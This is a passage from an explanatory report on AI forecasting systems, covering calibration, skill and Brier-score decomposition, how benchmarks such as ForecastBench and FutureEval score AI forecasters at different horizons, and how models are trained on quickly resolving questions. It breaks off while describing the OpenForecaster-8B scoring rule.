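# Does calibration learned on quickly resolving questions transfer to long-horizon forecasts?

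## What are calibration, skill and forecast horizon?

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event before anyone knows the outcome. Weather services have issued them for decades, and meteorologists developed many of the methods for judging them. Language models now make them too, about elections, prices, wars and new technology. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that the field still has to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question.

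Suppose an AI system has answered a thousand questions that each resolved within a few weeks, and the events to which it gave 70% happened about 70% of the time. A government department now asks it whether some event will happen within five years, and the system again gives 70%. Nobody can check that forecast for years, and even then a single outcome will be little evidence of whether 70% was right. The department therefore has to decide how much weight to give the system's record on short questions. That depends on what the record shows the system is good at, because a forecaster can be good in one way without being good in others.

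An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model with a program around it. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) calls this program a scaffold, and it leads the model through a long research process with prompts and tools. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. Several copies of the model search the news independently, and each estimates a probability. A supervising model then looks up the points on which they disagree and chooses a single probability. A final formula moves it away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge (an event with a true chance of 85% might get 60%). This last step is a form of recalibration, which means adjusting probabilities after a forecaster has stated them. The adjustment normally follows a rule fitted to earlier forecasts and their outcomes, so it can only draw on questions that have already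 closed.

### Horizon, calibration and the Brier score

The horizon of a forecast, which weather scientists call lead time, is the time between making the forecast and learning the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines an event question as a target with a resolution criterion and a resolution date $\tau$. The forecaster answers at an earlier time $t$, using only what was available before $t$, so the horizon is $\tau - t$. Forecasts on the same question can therefore have different horizons. For the question "Will this treaty be in force at the end of 2030?", a forecast made in late 2026 has a horizon of four years, and one made on Christmas Eve 2030 has a horizon of a week. The benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers several horizons for each event by collecting probabilities from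 models at scheduled times before the event resolves.

A set of forecasts is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Weather scientists call this reliability. A single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated, so the choice of set matters. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, warns that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance and skew the result toward the most common cases. If nine tenths of a forecaster's record is questions that closed within a month, its overall calibration mostly reflects its calibration at horizons of a month or less.

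To put a single number on forecast quality, most of the field uses the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt weather forecasters to say something other than what they believed. In its usual modern form it is the mean squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

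$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the distance between forecast and outcome makes the score proper, which means that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. If the penalty were the absolute distance, a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 30% and only 0.30 by saying 0%, so she would do better to exaggerate. With the squared distance, she expects to lose 0.21 by saying 30% and 0.30 by saying 0%. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) gives the absolute distance as an example of a score that is not proper.

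### Skill and the base-rate forecast

A Brier score means little until one knows how hard the questions were. The usual yardstick is the base-rate forecast, which gives every event its long-run average frequency (climatology, in weather and climate). In Brier's own example it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster with no idea which occasions would be wet did best to say 30% each time, and scored 0.21. (Brier printed 0.42, because he added up the errors for rain and for no rain.) Skill is the improvement over such a reference:

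$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{BS}{BS_{\text{ref}}}$$

A skill of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means they were no better than the reference, and a negative value means they were worse than the reference, which ignores the content of the questions.

Rare events show why this correction matters. If 1% of the events in some class happen, a forecaster who says 1% every time scores about 0.01, which looks excellent but reflects no insight into any particular case. The effect is smaller on ordinary questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave language models only the text of prediction-market questions, with no search. On questions that closed on or after June 30, 2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The base-rate forecast scored about 0.216, so the models' skill was only 11 to 15%. One small Qwen model scored 0.234, so its skill was negative.

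The reference forecast has to be sensible, though. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* examines forecasts of European summer temperature made one to three months ahead, over years with a clear warming trend. The forecasts cut the error score by more than a third relative to the long-run average, but by less than a quarter relative to a simple rule that started from the previous summer's temperature. Over five or fifty years, a trend can move further from the long-run average, which makes that average easier to beat for reasons that have little to do with the forecaster.

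### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into parts that measure different things. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let group $k$ contain $n_k$ forecasts with stated probability $p_k$, let $\bar{o}_k$ be the fraction of events in that group that happened, and let $\bar{o}$ be the fraction that happened overall. Then

$$BS = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

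The miscalibration term is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. The formula measures it by how far the groups' frequencies are from the overall frequency, and subtracts it because better discrimination lowers the score. Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast, which the forecaster cannot change.

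Murphy's own names for the first two terms were reliability and resolution. The labels above follow *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023), since forecasters also say that a question "resolves" when its outcome arrives. (Some meteorologists keep "discrimination" for a closely related quantity, which starts from the outcomes and asks what the forecasts had been.)

With the base rate as reference, skill equals (discrimination − miscalibration) / uncertainty. A forecaster beats the base rate only if it gains more from separating likely events from unlikely ones than it loses from stating probabilities that don't match how often the events happen. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructs a forecaster who sorts events into six equally common groups and states the correct probability for five of them, but says 100% for the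 sixth, where events happen 55% of the time. The overconfidence in that one group makes the forecasts as a whole score slightly worse than always stating the base rate.

### One hundred questions

Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, 30 of which resolve yes. A says 30% every time. B says 60% on 40 questions, of which 24 resolve yes, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 resolve yes. C sorts the questions into the same two groups as B but says 90% for the first and 0% for the second.

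| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.042 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.192 | 0.09 |

B's discrimination comes from how far each group's rate is from the overall rate of 30%: $0.4 \times (0.6-0.3)^2 + 0.6 \times (0.1-0.3)^2 = 0.06$. C has the same discrimination because C sorted the questions in the same way, but C's overconfidence cancels most of the benefit.

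A is calibrated but has no skill. Anyone who checked only whether stated probabilities matched frequencies would rate A and B as equals. C has some skill but is miscalibrated, which is much easier to repair than A's lack of skill. Replacing each 90% with 60% and each 0% with 10%, the frequencies in C's own record, turns C's forecasts into B's. The miscalibration term is the amount by which this repair would lower a forecaster's score, as Siegert shows (here 0.192 − 0.15 = 0.042). No adjustment of this kind helps A, because A gives every question the same probability.

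Toth, Talagrand and Zhu (2005), in *The Attributes of Forecast Systems*, also argue that the two properties are independent in weather forecasting generally, and that statistical correction after the fact can improve only calibration. They give the example of a system that predicts heavy snow before every rainy day and light snow before every dry one. The system discriminates perfectly between rainy and dry days. Its developers may be content, since a lookup table would correct the forecasts, but a member of the public who takes them literally will be badly misled. Toth and colleagues add that the lookup table, which is built from past cases, works only if both the forecasting system and the world it forecasts continue to behave as they did when those cases were recorded.

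### What a longer horizon does to the numbers

Now suppose A, B and C answer the same type of question further ahead, and the overall rate is still 30%. The evidence B used to pick out 40 likelier questions is less closely related to the outcome. At a middle horizon, 45% of the events in B's likelier group might happen, and 20% of the others. At a far horizon, 30% of the events in each group happen, so the sorting is useless. The Brier scores then depend on whether a forecaster notices that the evidence has weakened.

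| Forecaster | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B, adjusting to the true group frequencies | 0.15 | 0.195 | 0.21 |
| B, still saying 60% and 10% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| C, still saying 90% and 0% | 0.192 | 0.30 | 0.408 |

Skill can fall to zero as the horizon lengthens even when calibration stays perfect, as it does for the B who adjusts, whose skill goes from 0.29 to 0.07 to zero. Skill falls quickly because discrimination depends on the squares of the distances between the groups' rates and the overall rate, so halving those distances cuts discrimination to a quarter. Weather forecasts also lose skill with lead time.

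If B keeps forecasting as before, B does worse than if B adjusts. At the middle horizon, B still has real information about which events are likelier, but overconfidence cancels all of its benefit. At the far horizon, B would do better to answer 30% to every question. B's near-term record shows perfect calibration either way, so it can't be used to predict whether B will adjust.

### Three claims about transfer

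The question "Does calibration learned on quickly resolving questions transfer?" therefore combines three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

*Calibration transfers* if a forecaster whose probabilities match observed frequencies at short horizons also matches them at long ones. This requires knowing roughly how often distant events of a given kind happen, but nothing about particular ones. In Brier's rain example, the forecaster has to estimate the 30% from past records, and for a technology that does not exist yet there may be no records. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss predictions of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They warn that forecasters may be well calibrated on short, well-specified questions and poorly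 calibrated on long, fuzzy ones, and that the field has few resolved forecasts with which to check. Xu and colleagues likewise list calibration under distribution shift, where new cases differ systematically from those in the record, among the remaining problems for AI forecasters.

*Skill transfers* if the forecaster still beats the base-rate forecast at the long horizon. This is measured with the skill formula, using a reference forecast built for the same long-horizon questions. B has lost all skill by the long horizon whether or not B adjusts, but is miscalibrated only without the adjustment.

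*The ranking of forecasters transfers* if those who do best on short-horizon questions also do best on long-horizon ones. This could happen even if everyone's skill shrinks and everyone's calibration drifts. The ranking could also fail to transfer while some skill survives. In the table, C beats A at the near horizon, so a leaderboard of short-horizon questions would rank C above A. At the middle horizon C is far behind A, even though C can still tell likelier events from less likely ones and A cannot.

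Which claim matters depends on how the forecasts will be used. An organisation choosing one AI system out of ten needs only the ranking to hold. If it plans to multiply the system's probability by the cost of a disaster to decide how much to spend, it needs calibration, and a forecaster who knows only the correct base rate would be more useful than C.

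## How do AI forecasters score, and at what horizons?

Much of the evidence on how well AI systems forecast comes from two ongoing contests, ForecastBench and FutureEval. Both use questions about events that have not happened yet, so no forecaster can have seen the answers. In both, the best AI systems now score about as well as the best people. Most of those scores come from horizons between a week and six months. There is much less evidence on how scores change as the horizon grows, and the most detailed evidence comes from a computer game.

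### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. A program adds questions to a bank every night and releases a set of them every two weeks (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). AI teams have 24 hours to answer. Each set now holds 500 questions, half from datasets and half from markets, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's public data.

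The program creates each dataset question by putting a data series into a template. A question might be whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Other series cover economic statistics, share prices and facts recorded on Wikipedia. The forecaster gives a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, which fall 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days after the forecast. This design is close to ideal for studying transfer because only the horizon differs between a question's forecasts.

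Market questions come from sites where people bet on events or post probabilities, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. On a betting site, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens might sell for 36 cents, which traders read as a 36% chance. The forecaster gives one probability for each question, and the horizon is the time until the question resolves. ForecastBench supplies the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so entrants start from the crowd's estimate.

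In July 2024 the benchmark's managers asked 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, to forecast 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The public scored 0.121, and the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 even with the market prices in its prompt. By October 2025 the gap had narrowed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected that AI would match them in late 2026.

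### Which horizons the scores rest on

ForecastBench has a preliminary leaderboard, a main leaderboard, and a baseline leaderboard for forecasts made without market prices. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that a system appears on the preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically about ten days after it enters. After 50 days it joins the main leaderboard, which also counts market questions.

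The waiting times determine which horizons can count. After ten days, only the 7-day forecasts have come due. After 50 days, the 30-day forecasts have come due as well. The table shows when each horizon comes due for the first round, in which the superforecasters took part, and for an entry by Cassi AI, whose system led the main board in July 2026. (The entry's name gives its date as 10 May 2026.)

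| Horizon | Superforecasters, entered July 2024 | Cassi AI, entered May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | July 2024 | May 2026 |
| 30 days | August 2024 | June 2026 |
| 90 days | October 2024 | August 2026 |
| 180 days | January 2025 | November 2026 |
| 1 year | July 2025 | May 2027 |
| 3 years | July 2027 | May 2029 |
| 5 years | July 2029 | May 2031 |
| 10 years | July 2034 | May 2036 |

Cassi's system passed the superforecasters on market questions on 29 June, 50 days after it entered. When the Institute announced parity on 16 July, the system's dataset score could include only one-week and one-month horizons, and its resolved market questions had all closed within ten weeks.

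The superforecasters' record extends further. Karger and colleagues counted 422 resolved dataset forecasts for them over the four horizons up to 180 days, or about 105 per horizon. By August 2026 Dominus counted 521. The increase of 99 is about the number of forecasts the one-year horizon should have added when it came due. So roughly four fifths of the superforecasters' dataset score probably comes from horizons of six months or less, and the rest from one year.

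Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, objects that the resolved questions skew toward the shortest horizons, and these dates confirm this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The market questions are similarly skewed. The superforecasters answered 90 of them in July 2024, and only 57 had resolved two years later, so the events that take longest to settle are the most likely to be missing from the score.

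The published scores don't show how accuracy changes as the horizon lengthens. The 2024 leaderboards give each forecaster a single dataset score that pools horizons from 7 to 180 days, and the posts announcing the 2026 results likewise compare dataset, market and overall scores. The benchmark publishes its forecasts and outcomes, so anyone could calculate a separate score for each horizon.

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, but by mid-April three of them had fallen below as more questions resolved. Good Judgment attributes this to noise in a small sample. That may well be right, but the same thing would happen if the models forecast better a week ahead than a month ahead, because the 30-day forecasts resolve later. A score pooled across horizons can't distinguish between these explanations, so separate scores for each horizon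 would be useful.

### The parity dispute

According to the July announcement, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Tests of the hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. P-values this large mean that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. On the preliminary board, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgment, because dataset questions reward looking up figures and working out base rates, which language models do well.

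Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied a week later that the AI systems were competing against people who were no longer taking part. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and AI systems have answered different questions since. ForecastBench compares the two by adjusting for question difficulty, and the Institute agrees that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. This is somewhat overstated, because Karger and colleagues describe a nine-day exercise in which participants could see one another's forecasts and discuss them from about halfway through, though nobody could revise a forecast in the months that followed.

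Good Judgment's other main objection is that a model can score well by copying accurate market prices from its prompt, even if it has no forecasting ability of its own. The Institute itself had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

Dominus measured how much copying improves a forecaster's score. On the main board, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A forecaster's adjusted score on such a question is its Brier score minus the market's, so a negative score means it beat the market. The board then converts adjusted scores to the Brier Index, on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced the index in March 2026 in *Making Forecasting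 Scores Easier to Interpret*.

Submitting the supplied market price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 in August 2026. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored lower, at 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

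Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with adjusted scores of −0.022 and −0.017. The superforecasters' raw Brier score was 0.083 against the market's 0.100 on the same 57 questions, a skill score of about 17% relative to the market. Without the correction, both confidence intervals exclude zero. Dominus thinks skipping the correction is fair because other people had singled out these two entries beforehand. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the beginning, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out because it was doing well on many of the same questions.

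Copying the market price therefore explains much of the AI forecasters' performance on market questions. It probably doesn't explain Cassi's result, which was better than both the price it was given and the more recent price on the due date. The superforecasters also had the market price, and some wrote that they used it.

The kind of question behind a result matters more here than how far AI systems have caught up with people. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so there is little left to forecast. Good Judgment also complains that many of the market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as one asking whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

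It points instead to a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, a hindcast in which the AI system only matched the market. A week before the September 2025 decision, the system listed market trackers among its main starting points. Superforecasters stayed at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.0064.

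### FutureEval

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a contest between AI systems and people. Its *FutureEval* describes a leaderboard of models that all use a fixed prompt, tournaments for bots that outside developers build, and a team of paid Pro Forecasters who answer some of the same questions. The main tournament repeats every four months.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports results from the spring 2026 tournament, which ran from 7 January to 15 April. It covers 297 questions that resolved by the end of May, so no horizon exceeded five months. Typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March, so most resolved within weeks or a few months. The Pros answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each, while the bots had 90 minutes and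 could not see the Pros' forecasts.

Metaculus compares the teams with a logarithmic score. For a yes/no question, the bot team gets

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{Pros' probability for what happened}}\right)$$

A score of zero means the bot and Pro teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did (for example, 57% instead of 70%). In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

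*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which covers questions from May to August, gives the bot team a score of −0.26 against the Pros, with a p-value of 0.935. The Pros' lead was far smaller than the variation from question to question. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that had done best on separate questions. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so parity holds for a small group of top bots. Individually, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

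The Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season, tells a similar story. Alexander reports that humans took the top two places in spring 2026, with an AI system from the company Preseen third. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, wrote in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer cup. (He works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best people.)

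FutureEval's human forecasts are more recent than ForecastBench's, so Good Judgment's complaint about a frozen baseline does not apply to it. It is also strong evidence against the idea that AI systems only match people on questions that come from data tables. However, it cannot provide evidence about long horizons, because every question must resolve in time for the season's results. Good Judgment makes this point too, while citing Metaculus's results in the humans' favour. The team score combines calibration with discrimination, so a tie does not mean that bots and Pros are equally well calibrated.

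### Prophet Arena

A few benchmarks compare forecasts made at different lengths of time before the outcome. One is Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues' benchmark of scheduled forecasts, which takes its events from prediction markets. Their analysis covers 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. These events contained 72,136 yes/no markets, because an event such as a basketball championship has a market for each team. Markets within an event are closely related, so the amount of independent evidence is much closer to 1,367 than to 72,136.

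At each forecast time, every model receives the same recent news and current market prices, so the comparison tests how well a model uses information but not how well it searches for it. Yang and colleagues use the market's probability as the reference forecast.

Yang and colleagues plot the Brier score against the time left before resolution, in hours or days. Some models beat the market at the longer horizons, but the market does better as resolution nears. They attribute this to the models aggregating information more slowly, which makes sense if traders react to a goal or a vote count within minutes while the model works from a summary of earlier reports.

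AI forecasters do better relative to the market at longer horizons, which is encouraging. But a model can overtake the market while becoming less accurate itself, if the market's accuracy falls more. The longest horizons here are also still short compared with the years that matter to a government department.

Repeating the comparison over years would also require correcting the market prices. Buying a contract ties up money until the event resolves, so traders pay less than $1 even for a contract that is almost certain to pay out $1. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) proposes to estimate this discount from the prices of nearly certain contracts and use it to correct other prices. If a nearly certain contract with a year to run sells for 95 cents, then a price of 57 cents for another one-year contract corresponds to a probability of 60% (0.57/0.95). Without the correction, an AI system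 that forecast 60% would appear more accurate than the market when the two differed only by the discount. The discount is tiny over a few days, so it should have little effect on Prophet Arena.

Differences in calibration between subjects can also look like effects of horizon, for example when a sample's short-horizon questions are mostly about sport and its long-horizon questions are mostly about politics. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that the calibration of prediction markets differs so much by subject that pooling subjects hides the main source of variation. The paper recommends splitting results by both subject and horizon.

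Yang and colleagues report small calibration errors for many models, which is encouraging for forecasts over days. But this result is for their pool of events and doesn't establish that calibration stays constant as the horizon grows. Li and colleagues separate calibration from the rest of the Brier score on 3,000 markets drawn from more than 600,000, but they use the separation to compare categories of event, not horizons.

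### Seven horizons in a simulated world

The clearest evidence on horizon comes from *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight one another. The researchers stop a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a written report on the game so far, with tables, histories and maps. The forecaster then answers questions about every 30th turn from turn 90 to turn 270, which gives seven horizons, H1 to H7. Playing out the rest of the game provides the answers without a long wait.

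Thirty models answered 4,655 yes/no questions. Another 2,310 questions have numeric answers, such as the number of cities a civilization will have or the amount of money in its treasury. For these, a model gives five points of a probability distribution. The lowest, p10, is the value that the outcome should fall below 10% of the time.

Lee and colleagues report scores by horizon for nine models that completed every part of the study. On yes/no questions, the average Brier score rose from 0.205 at H1 to a peak of 0.287 at H5, then fell to 0.264 at H7. On numerical questions, the average error (a counterpart of the Brier score for whole distributions) rose at every step, from 0.134 to 0.639, which is 4.8 times as large. The models made almost no mistakes when asked about turn 60 itself, so they had understood the reports.

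Some of the growth in numerical error is unavoidable, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, because treasuries and empires have more time to diverge over 210 turns than over 30. The Brier scores are more informative because always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 at every horizon. The nine models' average score was worse than 0.25 at H5 and H7.

Murphy's decomposition turns this into a minimum for miscalibration. The uncertainty term can never exceed 0.25 and discrimination can never be negative, so

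$$\text{miscalibration} \geq BS - 0.25$$

The models' average miscalibration was therefore at least 0.037 at H5 and at least 0.014 at H7. The H5 figure is close to the 0.042 of forecaster C in the earlier example, who said 90% for events that happened 60% of the time. The Brier score at H1 is below 0.25 and gives no minimum, so these numbers don't show how much calibration worsened between H1 and H5, only that it was poor at long horizons. The models would have scored better there by answering 50% to every question, which means they stayed confident after their evidence had stopped being useful.

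The treasury questions show the deterioration more directly. The share of outcomes that fell below the models' 10th percentile (p10) rose with the horizon, reaching about half by H6 and H7, when it should have been only a tenth.

These results give reason to doubt calibration at long horizons, but they come from a simplified world. The questions all come from only 11 games, so one empire's collapse can affect many answers at once, which may be why the Brier score peaks at H5 instead of rising steadily. The computer players follow fixed rules, and 30 turns don't correspond to any number of months. The nine models include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. All nine answered from the report alone, without the search tools and final recalibration that the best forecasting systems use.

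Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between Brier scores in Freeciv and Brier scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which are about real data series. Models that did better on one tended to do better on the other, with many exceptions, so this is modest evidence that rankings carry over from one kind of question to another. The Freeciv scores average all seven horizons, so the correlation doesn't show whether the best models at H1 were also the best at H7.

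### How much of the error could anyone avoid?

A worse score at a longer horizon need not be the forecaster's fault. Let $q$ be the chance of an event given everything that anyone could know on the day of the forecast. A forecaster who says $p$ should expect a Brier score of

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Better forecasting can reduce the first part to zero, but it can't change the second. If the best attainable estimate is 70%, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21. The second part usually grows with the horizon, because more unforeseeable things can happen. But in practice each question resolves only once, as yes or no, and nobody observes $q$.

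Forecasters disagreed during 2026 about how much room for improvement remains. Recent results could mean that top forecasters are near the limit. Bots and Pros are almost level on FutureEval, and on ForecastBench no entry clearly beats the market once Dominus corrects for the number of tests. The market and other forecasters also mostly make their large errors on the same questions. Dominus finds that when the market's squared error on a question rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by about two thirds of a unit.

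Forecasters who read the same news and start from the same market price will make the same mistakes, whether or not those mistakes are avoidable. The Forecasting Research Institute treats the superforecasters' score as a human reference point and says AI systems may exceed it.

The best evidence of shared, avoidable error comes from forecasts about AI itself. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. His example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. One such miss would prove little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but a run of misses in the same direction is harder to explain by chance. However, Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain.

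In the simulated world, at least 0.037 of the models' 0.287 score at H5 was avoidable, because forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. To find the rest of the avoidable error, Lee and colleagues suggest restarting the same game many times with different random numbers and counting how often each event happens. That frequency would be close to $q$, so it would separate errors caused by bad forecasting from those caused by chance at each horizon.

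The real-world contests don't separate forecasters' errors from the effects of unforeseeable events, so it is unclear how much of any decline in accuracy between a week and a year comes from the forecaster. The simulated results suggest that some of it would, because unforeseeable events can't explain why models do worse than always forecasting 50%.

### The longest live record

The longest fixed horizon that has come due on ForecastBench is one year, and no live contest described here has scored AI forecasters at a longer fixed horizon. A market question from ForecastBench's first round could have taken more than a year to resolve, but as of December 2026 its horizon could not have exceeded two years and five months. The published market scores don't identify such questions.

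The systems with a one-year record are older than the ones people would now want to use. Their forecasts date from December 2025 or earlier, and the earliest came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By early December 2026, Cassi's May entry had reached the 180-day horizon.

Other forecasts with stated horizons are still pending. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes probabilities from three AI forecasting companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, alongside those from Metaculus and, for six events, a panel of experts. Readers can filter the questions by horizon and see which have resolved. The companies made their forecasts on different dates between mid-June and late July, so a fair comparison will have to account for the extra information available at the later dates.

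ForecastBench's first three-year forecasts come due on 21 July 2027. When Karger and colleagues described the benchmark in 2024, they had funding to maintain it until at least mid-2027.

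## What does training on quickly resolving questions improve?

A general-purpose language model picks up some forecasting ability from the text in its training data. Researchers can improve this ability by giving the model thousands of forecasting questions and rewarding it for good probabilities. In published tests, this greatly improves calibration and slightly improves discrimination, and some of the gains carry over to questions from other sources. But both the training and test questions mostly resolve within weeks or months.

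### How a model learns from outcomes

The training needs many questions with known answers. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues made these questions from newspaper articles. One language model read each article and wrote up to three questions about the events in it. Another discarded the flawed questions, kept the best one from each article and rewrote any that gave away the answer. This turned 248,321 articles into 52,183 questions. Before the rewriting, over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer. When the researchers left these hints in, training made the forecasting model's predictions worse.

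The training itself repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a question, usually with news articles from before a cutoff date.
2. It reasons about the question several times over (four times in one study, up to 32 in another), and ends each attempt with a probability.
3. A program scores each probability against the outcome with a proper scoring rule.
4. The program subtracts the average score of the attempts from each one. It then adjusts the model so that reasoning with an above-average score becomes more likely and the rest less likely.

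Suppose the model's four attempts give 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% to an event that then happens. With the negative Brier score as the reward, they earn −0.36, −0.20, −0.09 and −0.02, for an average of −0.17. Training favours the reasoning behind 70% and 85% because those attempts scored above average. If the event had a 60% chance, though, it would not have happened four times out of ten, and training would then have favoured the lower answers. A single outcome is therefore a noisy signal, but with a proper scoring rule, the updates balance over many questions when the forecasts match how often such events happen.

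### Why the questions resolve soon

The training program can't compute a reward until the question resolves. The outcome must also come after the model's knowledge cutoff, since otherwise the training data might contain it. Suppose a model's knowledge cutoff is January 2025 and its forecasting training begins in January 2026. Every usable question resolves within those twelve months. Asking a question as if it were 2020 doesn't lengthen the horizon much, because the model's training data already covers 2020 to 2024.

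Long-horizon questions are also scarce within that window. If people ask questions at a steady rate over the year, 98% of those with a one-week horizon resolve by the end of it, but only a quarter of those with a nine-month horizon do. Chandak and colleagues had to go back five years to collect 20,000 resolved questions from the prediction site Manifold for a side experiment, because many of its questions resolve slowly.

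Other training sets cover similar periods. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) also generated questions from news. The same team worked with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on a larger set, which they used to compare rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from Polymarket and had the model forecast each event on several dates.

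| Training set | Size | Period | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | 52,183 questions | Articles from June 2023 to April 2025 | News stops one month before resolution |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 questions | Forecasts dated July 2024 to January 2025 | Days to several weeks |
| Turtel and colleagues, scoring rules | 7,076 questions | Events from July 2024 to January 2026 | 7 to 90 days |
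| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events, 3,965 forecasts | Forecasts dated August 2025 to February 2026 | Several dates before each event |

### OpenForecaster-8B

Chandak and colleagues used their questions, plus 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus, to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They called the result OpenForecaster-8B. Most of the questions are open-ended, so the model has to name an answer and give the probability $q$ that it is right. The score is a variant of the Brier score in which higher is better:

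$$S = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

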